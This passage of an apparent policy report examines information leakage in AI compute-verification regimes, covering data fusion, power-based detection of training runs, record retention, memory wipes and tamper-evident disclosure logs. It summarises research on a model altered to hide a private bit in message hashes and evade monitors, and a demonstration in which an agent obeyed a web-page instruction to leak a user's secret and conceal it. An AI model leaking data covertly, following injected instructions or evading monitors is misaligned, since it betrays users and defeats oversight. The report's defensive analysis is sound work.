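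A channel with four permitted answers avoids this difficulty. Engineers can check the short piece of code that filters the answers, and the 80-bit limit then holds whatever the model does. The limit doesn't cover information leaked through the delay before an answer or through a flaw in the enclave, so the parties would still have to test for those. They would also have to confirm that the system in use is the one they checked. When Feng and Stiller kept the model and prompts the same but ran the prompts in batches instead of one at a time, the verdict on whether a model leaked changed in one of 48 cases.

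## What inspection data reveal when combined with other sources

The 80-bit limit holds whatever else the verifier knows, but how much it can learn from those bits depends on its other knowledge. Data fusion can reveal a secret by combining an answer that reveals nothing by itself with a single outside fact.

### An answer that is harmless on its own

Two answers that are harmless separately could together reveal a secret, and an outside source can take the place of one of them. Suppose a site has two halls, A and B, and in any week each is equally likely to be running or idle, whatever the other is doing. The operator wants to keep hall A's activity secret. Satellite images of heat from the cooling units show whether hall B is running, but they reveal nothing about hall A because it shares its cooling with a neighbouring factory. The agreed program reports "yes" if exactly one hall is running,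 an operation called exclusive or (XOR).

| Hall A (secret) | Hall B (visible from space) | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Idle | No |
| Idle | Running | Yes |
| Running | Idle | Yes |
| Running | Running | No |

The report alone reveals nothing about hall A, but with the satellite picture the rival can work out what hall A did each week. For example, if hall B is idle and the report is "yes", hall A must be running.

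Ordinary mutual information misses this leak. Conditional mutual information measures what the output *O* adds about the secret *S* for an observer who already has outside information *W*:

I(*S*; *O* | *W*) = H(*S* | *W*) − H(*S* | *W*, *O*).

With only the satellite picture, the rival is completely unsure about hall A, so H(*S* | *W*) is 1 bit. Adding the report removes that uncertainty, so the conditional leakage is 1 bit. Without the picture, the report leaks zero bits.

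Outside information can also make a channel less revealing. In *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, Vaynman points out that when commercial satellite images already show where a base is, inspecting the base no longer reveals its location. A query budget limits how much a rival can learn from inspections even when the parties can't list all of the rival's other sources.

### Clues that add up

Most outside facts only change the probability that a suspected secret is true. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a site runs a military project, and then finds three clues. Each clue has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often it appears at military sites than at civilian ones. If the clues are independent, the rival multiplies its odds by each ratio. The clues and ratios are invented.

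| Clue | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None yet** | – | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| **The channel shows sudden bursts of work** | 3 | 3 to 9 | 25% |
| **Satellite images show a new guarded fence** | 4 | 12 to 9 | 57% |
| **Job advertisements ask for security clearance** | 2 | 24 to 9 | 73% |

Without the channel, the rival would have reached odds of 8 to 9, or 47%. The channel's clue therefore raises the probability by 26 percentage points when the rival has the other two clues, but by only 15 points when it has no others.

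Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the clues are independent among military sites and also among civilian ones. Suppose every operator with a guarded fence, including a bank, also asks its staff for security clearance. The advertisements then add no evidence beyond the fence, and the probability stays at 57%. If all three clues always appeared together, they would count as one. An analyst who multiplied the ratios anyway would be too confident, and the inspected party could suffer for a project that did not exist. Correlation can also strengthen the evidence, since two clues that are worthless separately can be conclusive together, as in the two-hall example. To account for correlation, the analyst needs to know how often the whole combination occurs at each kind of site, which is hard to estimate from a few examples.

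*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) quantifies one example of correlated evidence. During training, chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so a site's power use rises and falls rhythmically. The paper's detector looks for this rhythm in five-minute stretches of simulated meter readings. It found at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise, which varied the amount of work in each step, cut detection to 27% of the stretches.

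A day contains 288 such stretches, yet 13% of the disguised runs in the simulation were still undetected after a day. The stretches of one run share the same average rhythm and background, so a run that is hard to detect in one stretch tends to stay hard to detect in the next. If the stretches were independent, about 78 would raise a flag during a disguised run, compared with about three at a compliant site, and practically every run would be caught.

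### What a rival could combine with reports from an AI site

Daley worries that a rival could combine even narrow compliance reports with power use, satellite images, hiring, publications and supply-chain movements. The table shows how this might work, but all of its inferences are conjecture because nobody has tested them on data from an AI agreement.

| Information from the channel | Outside sources | What the rival might infer |
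|---|---|---|
| **Dates of attestations** | Hiring, publications, product launches | When a laboratory starts and finishes a new generation of models |
| **Outages** | Power data, satellite images | How reliable the national computing base is, and which power supplies it depends on |
| **Chip availability** | Supplier documents, shipping records | How quickly the state could mobilise computing power in a crisis |
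| **Total computation** | Power use, chip type | How many chips the site has and how busy they are |

Finally, a rival can combine a site's peak power demand with its reported operations to estimate how busy its chips were, without seeing the chip declaration. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that an H100, a widely used AI chip, accounts for about 1 kilowatt of server power in practice, and that cooling adds 30% to 110%. A site with a peak demand of 32 megawatts therefore has about 15,000 to 25,000 chips. If the channel reports 6.2 × 10^25 operations for the quarter, as in the earlier example, and each chip can perform 10^15 a second, the chips were between 32% and 52% busy.

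The rival would need to know the type of chip. According to Scher and Thiergart, performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year, so a wrong guess about the chips' age would make the estimate inaccurate. Suppliers' public statements and private documents could reveal the type, since Baker and colleagues note that these sources can help reveal hidden data centres.

Researchers have measured what some of these outside sources reveal, mostly to find hidden computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI combined permits, company documents and satellite images to locate the sites of 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Satellites reliably detect sites above about 10 megawatts but may miss smaller ones. A rival could probably match many anonymous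 reports to the largest buildings, while a report about a small site might be the rival's first evidence that the site exists.

Electricity data can expose much smaller loads. Parshall calculates that a cluster of 16 H100s uses about 26 kilowatts, as much as some 20 American homes, and that a utility could often detect it switching on at night from a meter serving about 1 megawatt of demand. In British Columbia, the utility BC Hydro found illegal cannabis farms, which Parshall estimates used 20 to 40 kilowatts each, by comparing the electricity entering neighbourhoods with the amounts on customers' meters. Neither set of readings could have located the farms alone. BC Hydro eventually cut annual electricity theft by more than 80%.

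A foreign government can't just ask for another country's meter readings, but it can get data in other ways. Lohn (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, described China buying compiled data from vendors, extending its sensor coverage through its position in the drone and autonomous-vehicle markets, and intercepting data in transit. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance? (2026)* recommends using financial and procurement intelligence to find training runs spread over many sites, and the same intelligence could help a rival study declared ones.

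More data will not always improve inferences. *Espionage in Our AI Future (2026)*, an article published by the CIA, predicts that AI will make technical intelligence collection cheap but also flood the world with disinformation and noise. If governments can easily fake job advertisements, an advertisement becomes weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio closer to 1.

### Evidence from related experiments

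The closest experiments involve AI agents and scientific computing. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI assistants combine facts from separate conversations. Its benchmark, MemJoin, has 288 invented cases. In a typical case, a user gives the date of an appointment, later mentions the code used to book it, and then comes across a directory that lists the code as a counselling programme. The assistant is then given an ordinary task, such as writing a packing list, and told not to volunteer private facts.

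With six memory systems, the assistant disclosed the full secret in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. The rate was 22.9% when it received the complete conversations and zero when it received no history. A case counted as a disclosure only if the secret appeared in at least two of three attempts.

Yang and colleagues then replaced the names and identifiers that linked the records, but left the service, place and date visible. Across 207 cases compared before and after the change, disclosure fell from 16.4% to 7.7% with one memory system and from 15.0% to 1.9% with another. Disclosure therefore depended on the links between facts as well as the facts themselves.

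These rates probably understate what a hostile analyst could do with the same records, because the assistant was working on a different task, whereas an intelligence service would be looking for the secret. When the researchers built the benchmark, they kept only cases in which at least two of three AI models could recover the secret from the full history. But the test was also easier than real espionage, because each case had only four or five conversations, while a state has to find the relevant records among millions.

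*Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues, 2026) studied a sender altered to leak private information. A small language model read invented incident reports and wrote messages directing each incident to the right team. Each report also contained a private bit that the task didn't need. The altered sender wrote up to 16 ordinary messages and sent the first whose hash ended in that bit, so anyone who knew the rule could recover the bit by hashing the message. This worked in all 8,192 test rounds. The messages still directed 98.60% of incidents correctly, compared with 98.90% for an honest sender.

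Monitors that checked for odd wording or structure did no better than chance. A monitor designed with knowledge of the trick could detect it fairly reliably from 16 messages. A subtler version evaded that monitor too, and still revealed the bit in 97.7% of rounds.

The sender can also combine the private bit with a secret random bit shared with the receiver, as with the two halls. In the balanced case that Pandey and colleagues analyse, the message then reveals no more about the private bit than an honest one would, even to an auditor who knows the bit's true value. The receiver can still recover the private bit by using the shared one. Replacing the free text with one of 16 fixed destinations or "reject" reduced the recovery rate to 49.95%, which is no better than guessing, and the paper proves that a shared key can't overcome this limit.

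This experiment resembles a case where a rival has planted code in the reporting program. It is less informative about a rival that only reads honest reports. Even so, 18.8% of honest messages mentioned at least one private field despite an instruction not to. The test used only one model and one invented task.

Evidence on timing is thinner. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* argues that the timing of jobs at a shared scientific instrument can reveal a laboratory's research strategy, but notes that evidence for this is missing. It cites a measurement from a supercomputer on which up to 96 participants jointly trained a model. As participants joined, communication time per round rose from about 33 seconds to 275, mostly because they had to wait for one another. Someone timing the rounds could therefore learn something about how many were taking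 part.

The paper's adversaries are partners who follow the rules but study everything they receive, much like a rival government in a monitoring agreement. The study found a signal in the timings but did not test whether it could be used to identify a participant or a research plan, so it does not show how much a state could learn.

### How to test for fusion

To measure fusion, a leak test must give both teams the kind of outside data a real rival would have, but give only one team the channel. The table applies this to the two worked examples, and its last column assumes all three clues are present.

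| What the red team has | Chance of being right about hall A | Probability of a military project |
|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | 50% | 10% |
| **The channel only** | 50% | 25% |
| **Outside data only** | 50% | 47% |
| **Both** | 100% | 73% |

The channel adds 50 percentage points in the first example and 26 in the second. A test that ignored the outside data would have measured increases of 0 and 15 points.

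Realistic outside data are hard to prepare. Engineers can plant a fictional military project in a site's records, but real satellite images would contradict it. They could simulate matching images and power readings, but the result would depend on the quality of the simulation. They could also use old projects whose history has since become public. The red team would get the records and outside data from before a model was announced, and would have to estimate its release date. Few such cases exist, and an AI analyst may already know the answers from its training data.

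Neither government will reveal what its intelligence service holds, so the parties could run the test with public data, then add data anyone can buy, then readings a skilled spy might steal, and report the leak at each stage. They would still miss sources nobody had thought of. *Privacy Foundations* makes the general point that a review can be complete only for the observers and channels on its list.

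The red team also needs to see the whole series of reports. Pandey and colleagues describe two messages that each look like a fair coin toss but always match, a pattern that no test of single messages can detect. Protecting each channel separately also doesn't guarantee the same protection for all of them together. *Privacy Foundations* proposes one attack that uses only timing and another that combines timing with the finished model and public membership lists. Testing both would show whether a channel that seems safe alone becomes dangerous when combined with other information.

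### Defences and their cost in warning time

Dates are most revealing when a program sends a message because something has happened, such as the start of a declared run. The parties can prevent this by sending reports of the same length on a fixed schedule, whether or not there is any news. However, a fixed schedule delays bad news until the next report.

Suppose a site with 200,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, secretly starts a run of 3 × 10^26 operations. At full speed, the run would pass the 10^26 threshold after 5.8 days and finish after 17.4, which leaves 11.6 days for a warning.

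| Reports | Longest wait after the threshold | Shortest warning before the run ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Daily** | 1 day | 10.6 days |
| **Weekly** | 7 days | 4.6 days |
| **Every 30 days** | 30 days | None |
| **Every 90 days** | 90 days | None |

Daley says that a regime which detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". At a large site, quarterly reports could easily come that late.

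The parties can avoid much of this drawback by separating alarms from routine figures. A daily report that states only whether an undeclared run has passed the threshold would be the same every day at every compliant site, so it would reveal nothing about the site's permitted work. Totals and progress reports on declared runs vary with that work and could wait until the end of the quarter. The reporting equipment would need its own power supply, because a missing daily message would reveal an outage. False alarms and the investigations that followed would still disclose something.

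Detection also takes time. In the simulation by Kimpson and colleagues, the detector flagged 44% of the best-disguised runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Even a daily report could therefore miss a run on its first day.

If each report is delayed by a fixed period, a rival with stored satellite images can subtract the delay and still match the dates. The delay does make news of an outage less useful to someone planning an attack, because the operator will probably have repaired the fault by then. But delaying weekly reports by three days would cut the shortest warning in the example from 4.6 days to 1.6. Vaynman notes that for agreements on military exercises or deployments, a few days may be enough for a hidden violation to matter.

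Batching several sites into one report makes it harder to match the figures with local power data. But if the report gives a total, a rival that can estimate the figures for all but one site can subtract them to get the last, much as BC Hydro did with its customers. A single yes-or-no answer for 30 sites avoids this, but after an alarm the verifier must take time to find out which site caused it.

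Coarser reporting adds no time if the equipment simplifies only the result, but a less precise meter can make the check unreliable. Kimpson and colleagues' detector found 94% of training runs when the meter averaged its readings over half a second, but only 32% when it averaged them over a full second. The precise readings need an information barrier because their rhythm depends partly on the model's size and how the operator divides the work among the chips.

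The parties can also remove the links between reports, as Yang and colleagues did with their records. Each report could carry a new random label instead of the site's name, and the key would stay inside the building. This would make it harder for the verifier to follow one site from quarter to quarter, so the program would have to keep the running totals itself. Removing information can also make a system less useful. When Yang and colleagues masked the personal details themselves, disclosure fell to zero, but with one memory system the assistant's task completion rate fell from 20.2% to 5.2%.

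Another approach is to hide the power signal from outside observers. Kimpson and colleagues describe energy storage that discharges while the chips calculate and recharges while they communicate, so that a meter outside sees a steady load. If the agreed meter sits between the storage and the chips, the verifier can still detect training, but an observer on the public grid can't see the fluctuations. The operator has to pay for the equipment and the energy lost in each cycle.

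Storage of this kind smooths changes that last about a second. To hide a one-day shutdown at a 32-megawatt site, the operator would have to absorb 768 megawatt-hours, or keep the chips busy with meaningless work. The meaningless work would also weaken a check that Parshall suggests, which compares grid readings with power monitoring inside declared sites to limit how much computing an operator could hide there. The verifier would need the workload records to confirm that the extra work was meaningless.

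## Limiting retention and letting the inspected party audit it

A verifier can recheck workload records only if someone has kept them, but the longer they are stored, the more opportunities there are to steal them. Daley's standard therefore limits retention and lets the inspected party audit how others handled the information.

### From collection to deletion

In Cankaya's proposed system, the operator keeps the readable data and both sides keep the hashes. The table shows how that system handles one hour of a data centre's traffic.

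| Stage | Who has the readable data | What the verifier has | Who can have the record examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Collection** | The operator and, briefly, the network tap | Hashes | Nobody yet |
| **Storage** | The operator | Hashes | The verifier, by issuing a challenge |
| **Examination** | The operator and the sealed evaluation computers | Hashes | The evaluation computers, running agreed programs |
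| **After the verdict** | The operator, and the evaluation computers until someone wipes them | Hashes and a verdict | The verifier, by issuing a new challenge |
| **After deletion** | Nobody, if the deletion worked | Hashes and a verdict | Nobody |

Missing data count as a failed challenge, so the parties have to agree on a date after which the operator may delete the data, and the verifier has to issue its challenges before that date.

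Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping usage data for a month adds around 0.01% to the cost of running a large model. Raw network traffic takes up more space because, as Cankaya and colleagues point out, chatbots often send each token in about 200 bytes of packaging. At the prices Baker and colleagues assumed, storing this traffic would add about 2% for a month and 23% for a year. Compression would reduce these figures a lot, since the packaging is nearly the same for every token.

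### How long to keep the evidence

Cankaya wants the verifier to be able to re-examine old records with newer software, because a cheater would then have to evade future detection methods as well as current ones. Old records also help if a whistleblower comes forward a year after a violation. But better software could also extract secrets from those records that nobody can extract today. Although the sealed evaluation computers would run only agreed programs, someone who stole the records could analyze them with any software.

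Routine checks don't need long storage, because the parties could finish a few hundred random checks within days. Longer storage mainly helps catch violations that the first check missed.

The longer an operator keeps records, the more a single theft can expose. Suppose a spy has a 2% chance each year of stealing everything the operator has stored. Over ten years the chance of at least one theft is 18%, however long the operator keeps each record. But a theft would expose one quarter's records if the operator deletes them after 90 days, compared with 20 quarters' worth if it deletes them after five years. Deletion doesn't remove copies the spy already has.

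Baker and colleagues suggest storing records for perhaps days, especially where the checks have found no discrepancies. They also suggest storing only a random sample, but the operator could manipulate some ways of choosing it. If the rule were to keep every record whose hash falls in a certain range, the operator could make tiny changes to an incriminating record until its hash fell outside the range. The verifier could instead choose blindly from a list of hashes. It should choose after the work is finished, because an operator that learns the choices during the work could adjust the rest of it to them. Storing a 1% sample would keep 99% of the data from a thief, but a verifier with a tip about a particular conversation would probably find that the operator had not kept it.

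The parties could combine these methods by keeping everything for 90 days, a sample for two years, and only hashes and the cumulative total for each training run after that. If the verifier opens a dispute, the operator would have to keep the relevant records until the dispute ends. These holds need a time limit, or a verifier could preserve the whole archive by opening one dispute after another.

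### Who should hold the records

Leaving the records with the inspected party exposes the least information. The hashes prevent the operator from altering its records, so the main danger is that it destroys them. A cheater might prefer a failed challenge to a proven violation, and blame the loss on a fire or a faulty disk. Cankaya acknowledges that inspectors can't tell from a technical failure whether anyone caused it deliberately. The parties could require two copies in separate buildings, so that losing both would be harder to excuse.

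Some of the data belong to the operator's customers. Baker and colleagues suggest that a customer such as a hospital or a ministry could keep its own logs and submit them on request. They also consider exempting customers with small amounts of data, who would only confirm that their use was compliant. A cheater would need an impractical number of accomplices to hide a large violation this way. However, small customers might not notice if the operator used a somewhat smaller model than it had declared, which would make the accounting of computation less precise.

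Under joint custody, the operator encrypts the archive and each side holds half of the key. Neither half reveals anything alone, so a thief needs both. But either side can refuse to open the archive, and a cheating operator would refuse. The parties could instead split the key into three shares, give one to a neutral body, and let any two holders open the archive. The inspected party would then have to trust the neutral body not to side with the verifier.

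Custody by an international body would stop the operator from destroying evidence, but it would collect many countries' secrets in one place. An intelligence service might penetrate that body, as American intelligence did with UN inspections in Iraq in the 1990s. The 2025 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, mixes local and international custody. It bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from a training site, but requires the government to give the treaty's technical body copies of the model on request, including the finished version. That body would also share information about declared runs with the United States and China.

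That draft bans large training runs and requires approval for smaller ones, so its inspectors need to know much more than those in Daley's reference case. For a rule that only requires states to declare large runs, custody by the inspected party looks like the best choice.

### Wiping a computer's memory

Even if the operator keeps the archive, the evaluation computers make new copies of each sample they examine. Somebody then has to clear those computers' memory and convince the inspected party that it is clear.

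One way to check that data has been deleted is a proof of secure erasure, in which a computer fills its memory with data that the checker can predict, and then reads parts of it back. If the memory is full of the new data, it has no room for the old. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) reports the first practical tests of such methods, on small, cheap devices. The methods worked, although slow devices needed several seconds, and no method was best in every setting.

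Amodo Design, one of the companies that prototyped network taps, has tried to do the same for AI servers. samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, describes the procedure:

1. The checker sends the computer a short random number, called a seed.
2. The computer produces a long series of hashes from the seed, each depending on earlier ones, and fills its memory with them.
3. The checker asks for the hashes at random locations and allows about a millisecond for each answer.
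4. If the computer discarded some hashes to make room for a secret, it has to calculate them again and misses the deadline.

The processor in the test could calculate 40.9 million hashes a second, or 40,900 in a millisecond. The designers therefore arranged the series so that replacing a missing hash would take at least 65,536 calculations.

On a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, the program wiped more than 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of memory and all of an attached disk. The team then measured the speed of larger processors, including Nvidia's H200 AI chip, and estimated from these measurements that wiping one tray of a server based on Nvidia's newer GB200 would take 43 minutes, not counting its disks. This figure corrects an earlier one that left out part of the security requirement. Disks are much slower to wipe. The test drive took about 95 minutes to fill one terabyte, so filling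 15 terabytes could take more than a day.

Amodo designed the wipe to let a verifier check that an operator's machines hold nothing undeclared. An inspected party could also use it to check that the verifier's evaluation computer retained none of the data it had read. The parties could build that computer without disks to avoid the slowest step of the wipe.

Some memory always survives because the computer needs an operating system and drivers to carry out the wipe. The team hopes to keep this below one gigabyte. That is far too little to hold a one-terabyte model, but it could hold about half a million pages of text, so it would be a serious gap in a computer that had read secret code. The wipe must also cover every device at once, or a computer could move data from one disk to another ahead of the wipe. The team has not yet worked out how to wipe network switches.

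### What a proof of deletion leaves out

Even a perfect wipe shows only that one machine no longer holds the data. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) notes that research on memory erasure commonly assumes that the device gets no outside help during the test. A computer with a hidden connection could send the secret to an accomplice, pass the test, and fetch the secret back. The proof is therefore reliable only if the guards, cameras and one-way links around the room are reliable too.

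Ordinary deletion is even less reliable. When software overwrites a file on a flash drive, the drive usually writes the new version somewhere else and marks the old one as invalid without immediately erasing it. According to *Security of IoT Device* (2022), the most reliable way to check that data is gone is to read every physical block on the drive, which takes too much time and money to be practical.

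An operator can avoid this problem by encrypting the archive and later destroying the key. A typical key is only 32 bytes long, so destroying it is quick even for a huge archive. But anyone who saw the key could have copied it onto paper, and the operator can't prove that nobody did. The parties could also watch a machine shred the drives and check the serial numbers against a list. They would then know that those drives were gone, but not whether someone had copied them first.

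Human inspectors can't erase their memories, and a secrecy agreement only gives them a reason to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of AI auditors whose memory can be wiped. Reading a file doesn't change a model's weights, so the information an auditor gathers is stored in the computer's working memory and any logs. Wiping both leaves a fresh copy of the auditor with no information about the site. This works only if the wipe covers every machine the auditor ran on, and it can't retract answers the auditor has already sent out.

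Wiping an auditor after every session also prevents it from recognising patterns that span several inspections. If the parties want it to keep anything between sessions, such as a running total or an unresolved question, they should list that information in the disclosure specification.

### Logging each disclosure before it happens

Since the parties can't prove that every copy has been deleted, the inspected party also needs a reliable record of what has left the building. In Cankaya's design, the inspected party receives a copy of everything the verifier's equipment sends. The parties can keep these copies in an append-only log, where nobody can change an old entry unnoticed. As in Rowstron's audits, hashes would link the entries and both sides would sign them.

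Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, describe a system called CORDE that refuses to release data until it has logged them. They designed it for companies that run AI agents inside secure enclaves. The user's data stay in the enclave unless the system first declares them, which means recording their exact contents, the recipient and the stated reason. In an arms control setting, the inspected party would take the user's place. A disclosure works as follows:

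1. The agent needs to send something out, such as a web search.
2. It sends the contents, recipient and reason to a ledger in a separate enclave.
3. The ledger gives the entry the next number in that user's series, stores it and confirms.
4. The agent sends the data. Without the confirmation, it sends nothing.
5. When the user asks for the records, the ledger returns a signed statement of how many there are. If the statement gives 12 and only 11 arrive, the user knows that one is missing.

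The user includes a new random number with each request, and the ledger signs that number too, so the company can't reuse a statement from before the latest disclosures. The company could still try to run two ledgers, recording disclosures in one and showing the user the other. CORDE prevents this by having each ledger create its own signing key. Before handing over any data, the user checks which ledger the agent's enclave is tied to, and later accepts only records signed with that ledger's key.

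In a demonstration, a user gave an agent a secret reference number and asked it not to send the number to anyone. The user then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained an instruction to send the number to another address and not mention doing so, and the agent obeyed. Its reply gave only the opening hours, but the log showed the request containing the number. A second AI agent investigated inside the enclave and reported the cause to the company without revealing the number.

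The log therefore exposed the leak but did not stop it. A company can issue a new reference number, but a state that finds its training method in the log can't make the method secret again. The state could still use the log as evidence for a complaint and as a reason to suspend the channel.

The logging added little time. Shiina and colleagues ran 723 tasks that required many calls to outside services. The average task took 154.34 seconds with CORDE and 153.66 without it, an increase of 0.44%. Each declaration took about 43 milliseconds, which would be a larger share of the total time if the model were faster. They also recorded all 13,402 requests at the receiving end, and every one matched an entry in the log.

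The threat model is milder than in a contest between states. Shiina and colleagues assume that the company will avoid any cheating that leaves evidence, because it wants to keep its users' trust. An example of such cheating would be to declare an encrypted message that only the company can read. The log would record the message, but the user wouldn't know what it meant. A rival government might accept some suspicion in return for a valuable secret. The parties would therefore need to combine such a log with a narrow channel, in which every entry is one of a few agreed answers.

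CORDE also relies on the makers of the enclaves, and it does not cover timing signals or what recipients later do with the data. It puts no limit on how much a long series of disclosures reveals. The ledger keeps its keys in several enclaves, but if too many of them crash, users can no longer retrieve and verify the old records. Users may be unable to tell such a failure from an attempt to hide something.

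### A permanent log that contains less

A log that nobody can alter conflicts with a limit on retention, because any secret that enters it stays there. The operator therefore has to remove secrets before writing the entry. *Separating Disclosure from Authorization* (Oswal, 2026) describes a way to do this in a commercial system that decides what AI agents may do and keeps a permanent record of its decisions.

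The agent's computer first hashes the complete details of the action, then reduces them field by field before sending them on. For an email, for example, the system may need to know whether the recipient is outside the company, so it receives only the part of the address after the @ sign. Oswal classified 19 fields from five kinds of action. Eleven pass unchanged and six pass only in a reduced form. The other two, an email's subject line and the memo on a payment, never leave the computer.

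Because the hash covers the full record, the parties can later decide to hide another field without invalidating old entries. In a dispute, the operator can produce the full record, and an auditor can check that it matches the hash. A data centre could use the same method for its job log, sharing the type of chip and whether the amount of computation was above or below the threshold, but withholding the customer's name.

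Oswal's first attempt to shorten file paths leaked an identifier. The program replaced any part of a path that looked like an identification number, but it missed "patient-record-778812" because the number was attached to words. A test that searched the entire output for the identifier caught the error. Oswal then removed file names, and recommends dropping a whole component rather than trying to clean it.

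The hash can also reveal information. Oswal's formula leaves out the secret random number that an ordinary commitment includes, so an attacker who knows most of an action's details can keep testing guesses about the rest against the hash for as long as the log exists. An operator that added such a number would have to keep it for as long as anyone might dispute the record.

The rules for reducing the data also need protection. If an administrator reclassifies email subject lines as safe to pass on, every later one is disclosed, with no refusal or error to alert anyone. Oswal's system lets the data's owner set a limit that administrators can tighten but not loosen. The limit is off by default, which makes sense for a commercial product, but rival states would want it on from the start.

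Oswal has tested the system only in a few private pilots. The system never receives the full details, so it can't check whether the agent's computer hashed the real ones. Oswal suggests a zero-knowledge proof that the reduced fields came from the hashed data, but has not built one. Even with that proof, a dishonest operator could invent a complete record and hash it.

### Records that nobody made

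An append-only log shows whether anyone has removed or changed an entry, but not whether someone failed to make one. *Transformation Evidence and Coverage Reconciliation for Auditable Data Disclosure* (Doğru, 2026) addresses this problem for companies that put a gateway between automated programs and a database. The gateway issues a signed receipt for each access. A program that bypasses the gateway leaves no receipt, and the chain of existing receipts still looks intact.

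To find the gap, the auditor needs a second source. Doğru compares the receipts with the database's own activity counters. If the receipts cover tables A and B but the counters show activity on A, B and C, something has read table C without a receipt. The comparison doesn't count individual reads, because one request may cause several. A single receipt for table A could therefore hide any number of further reads of that table.

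Differences between the two systems' clocks can cause false alarms. In one case, a three-second gap made a proper access look like a bypass. Doğru's procedure labels such cases "indeterminate" rather than clean or suspicious. The document is a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, and may still change.

The comparison is much weaker if one company runs both the gateway and the database, since it can suppress the counters as well as the receipts. A data centre inspection is less exposed to this problem because the two sides have opposite interests. The verifier's computer can log which records it has read, while the inspected party's storage system counts how much data it has supplied. If the log accounts for 3.9 gigabytes and the storage system supplied 4.0, the inspected party can ask about the missing 0.1 gigabytes.

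The same reasoning applies to the operator's own logs. Scher and Thiergart describe software audit trails as a standard tool but are unsure how secure they could be for this purpose. A log that omits a forbidden job is still consistent, so only an outside measurement, such as the network taps' hashes or a power reading, could show that it is incomplete.

### Confidentiality rules in existing inspectorates

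Existing inspectorates protect secrets mainly through rules for their staff. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose confidentiality annex requires it to request only the information it needs. The OPCW classifies confidential material as Restricted, Protected or Highly Protected, according to the damage disclosure could cause. Staff may see this material only if their work requires it.

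The annex also allows plans and photographs that inspectors need only for one site to stay there under lock and key. The OPCW must store its own records in a form that doesn't directly identify the site, as far as effective verification allows. Employees sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave.

The OPCW's Director-General must investigate if there are sufficient signs of a breach. The Director-General can discipline staff and, in serious cases, waive their immunity so that national courts can act. A separate commission considers disputes between a member state and the organisation. But under the annex, the organisation is not liable for breaches by its staff, so an injured state might see an employee punished but receive no compensation from the OPCW.

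The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has similar obligations under its standard safeguards agreement for the Non-Proliferation Treaty (INFCIRC/153), which requires it to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may pass on only specific information that its governing board or staff need for their duties. A state can ask inspectors to read especially sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as it keeps the information available for later checks. The Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, also requires a strict confidentiality regime with procedures for handling breaches.

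These are precedents for custody by the inspected party and for limits on access. They give a state much less technical evidence than Daley asks for, because the state can't check what an inspector remembers or has copied at headquarters. Five years of secrecy after employment may be enough for a laboratory's schedule of experiments but not for a method that stays useful for longer.

The secrecy clause in the *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* resembles the IAEA's. It requires the division that gathers information to take precautions to protect commercial, industrial, security and state secrets. The clause sets no retention period and gives the inspected party no right to audit. The article on training is stricter and allows officials to read training data only under supervision, with a log of their access and safeguards against copying.

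For reports on banned research, the draft's commentary suggests borrowing a rule from intelligence sharing, under which nobody may pass information on without permission from its source. A state could use that rule to keep its secrets from spreading among the treaty's members. But the state could also use the rule to delay evidence of its own violation, so the treaty would have to exempt findings of non-compliance.

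### When an audit exposes the verifier

A complete audit log also contains information about the verifier. Baker and colleagues warn that openness about verification methods can help an inspected party fool the verifier. The verifier's choice of which records to check can reveal just as much. Suppose the verifier makes 300 random challenges over a 90-day quarter, an average of 0.14 for each hour of records. If an informant tells the verifier about a suspicious job and the verifier challenges five records from the same hour, the inspected party will see that the verifier has a tip and may work out who gave it.

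The verifier could hide these challenges by making similar clusters at random in other quarters, but it would then have to examine more innocent records. It could instead give the inspected party a full list of what it read and what it sent out, but keep its reasons secret. It would commit to each reason in advance, and a panel that both sides trust could open the commitment if the inspected party suspected spying.

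The parties could also delay the release of the log, perhaps by a year, so that the verifier can protect its informant and finish its investigation. But a dishonest verifier could then misuse the channel for a year before the inspected party could find out. The inspected party should therefore receive the log of what leaves the building immediately, and any delay should apply only to the list of records the verifier chose to examine. Delaying that list is possible only if someone other than the operator retrieves the records, because an operator that supplies them knows which ones the verifier wanted.

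## Why some leakage cannot be removed, and when it prevents agreement

Careful logging and deletion can show a state what its rival took from an inspection, but some information will reach the rival even if everyone follows the rules. No channel design can remove this leakage and still let the rival check compliance. The leakage comes from the compliance answer, evidence that is itself secret, requests and refusals, and what the rival already knows.

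### What an honest answer gives away

The fact an agreement is meant to reveal is often correlated with one the inspected party would rather hide. In Daley's reference case, states must declare large training runs. Suppose a rival thinks a laboratory is equally likely to be keeping up with the leaders or falling behind. A laboratory that is keeping up declares a large run in 90% of quarters, and one that is falling behind does so in 30%. A declaration then raises the rival's estimate that the laboratory is keeping up from 50% to 75%, while a quarter without one lowers it to 12.5%. On average, observing one quarter gives the rival about 0.3 bits of information about the laboratory's position.

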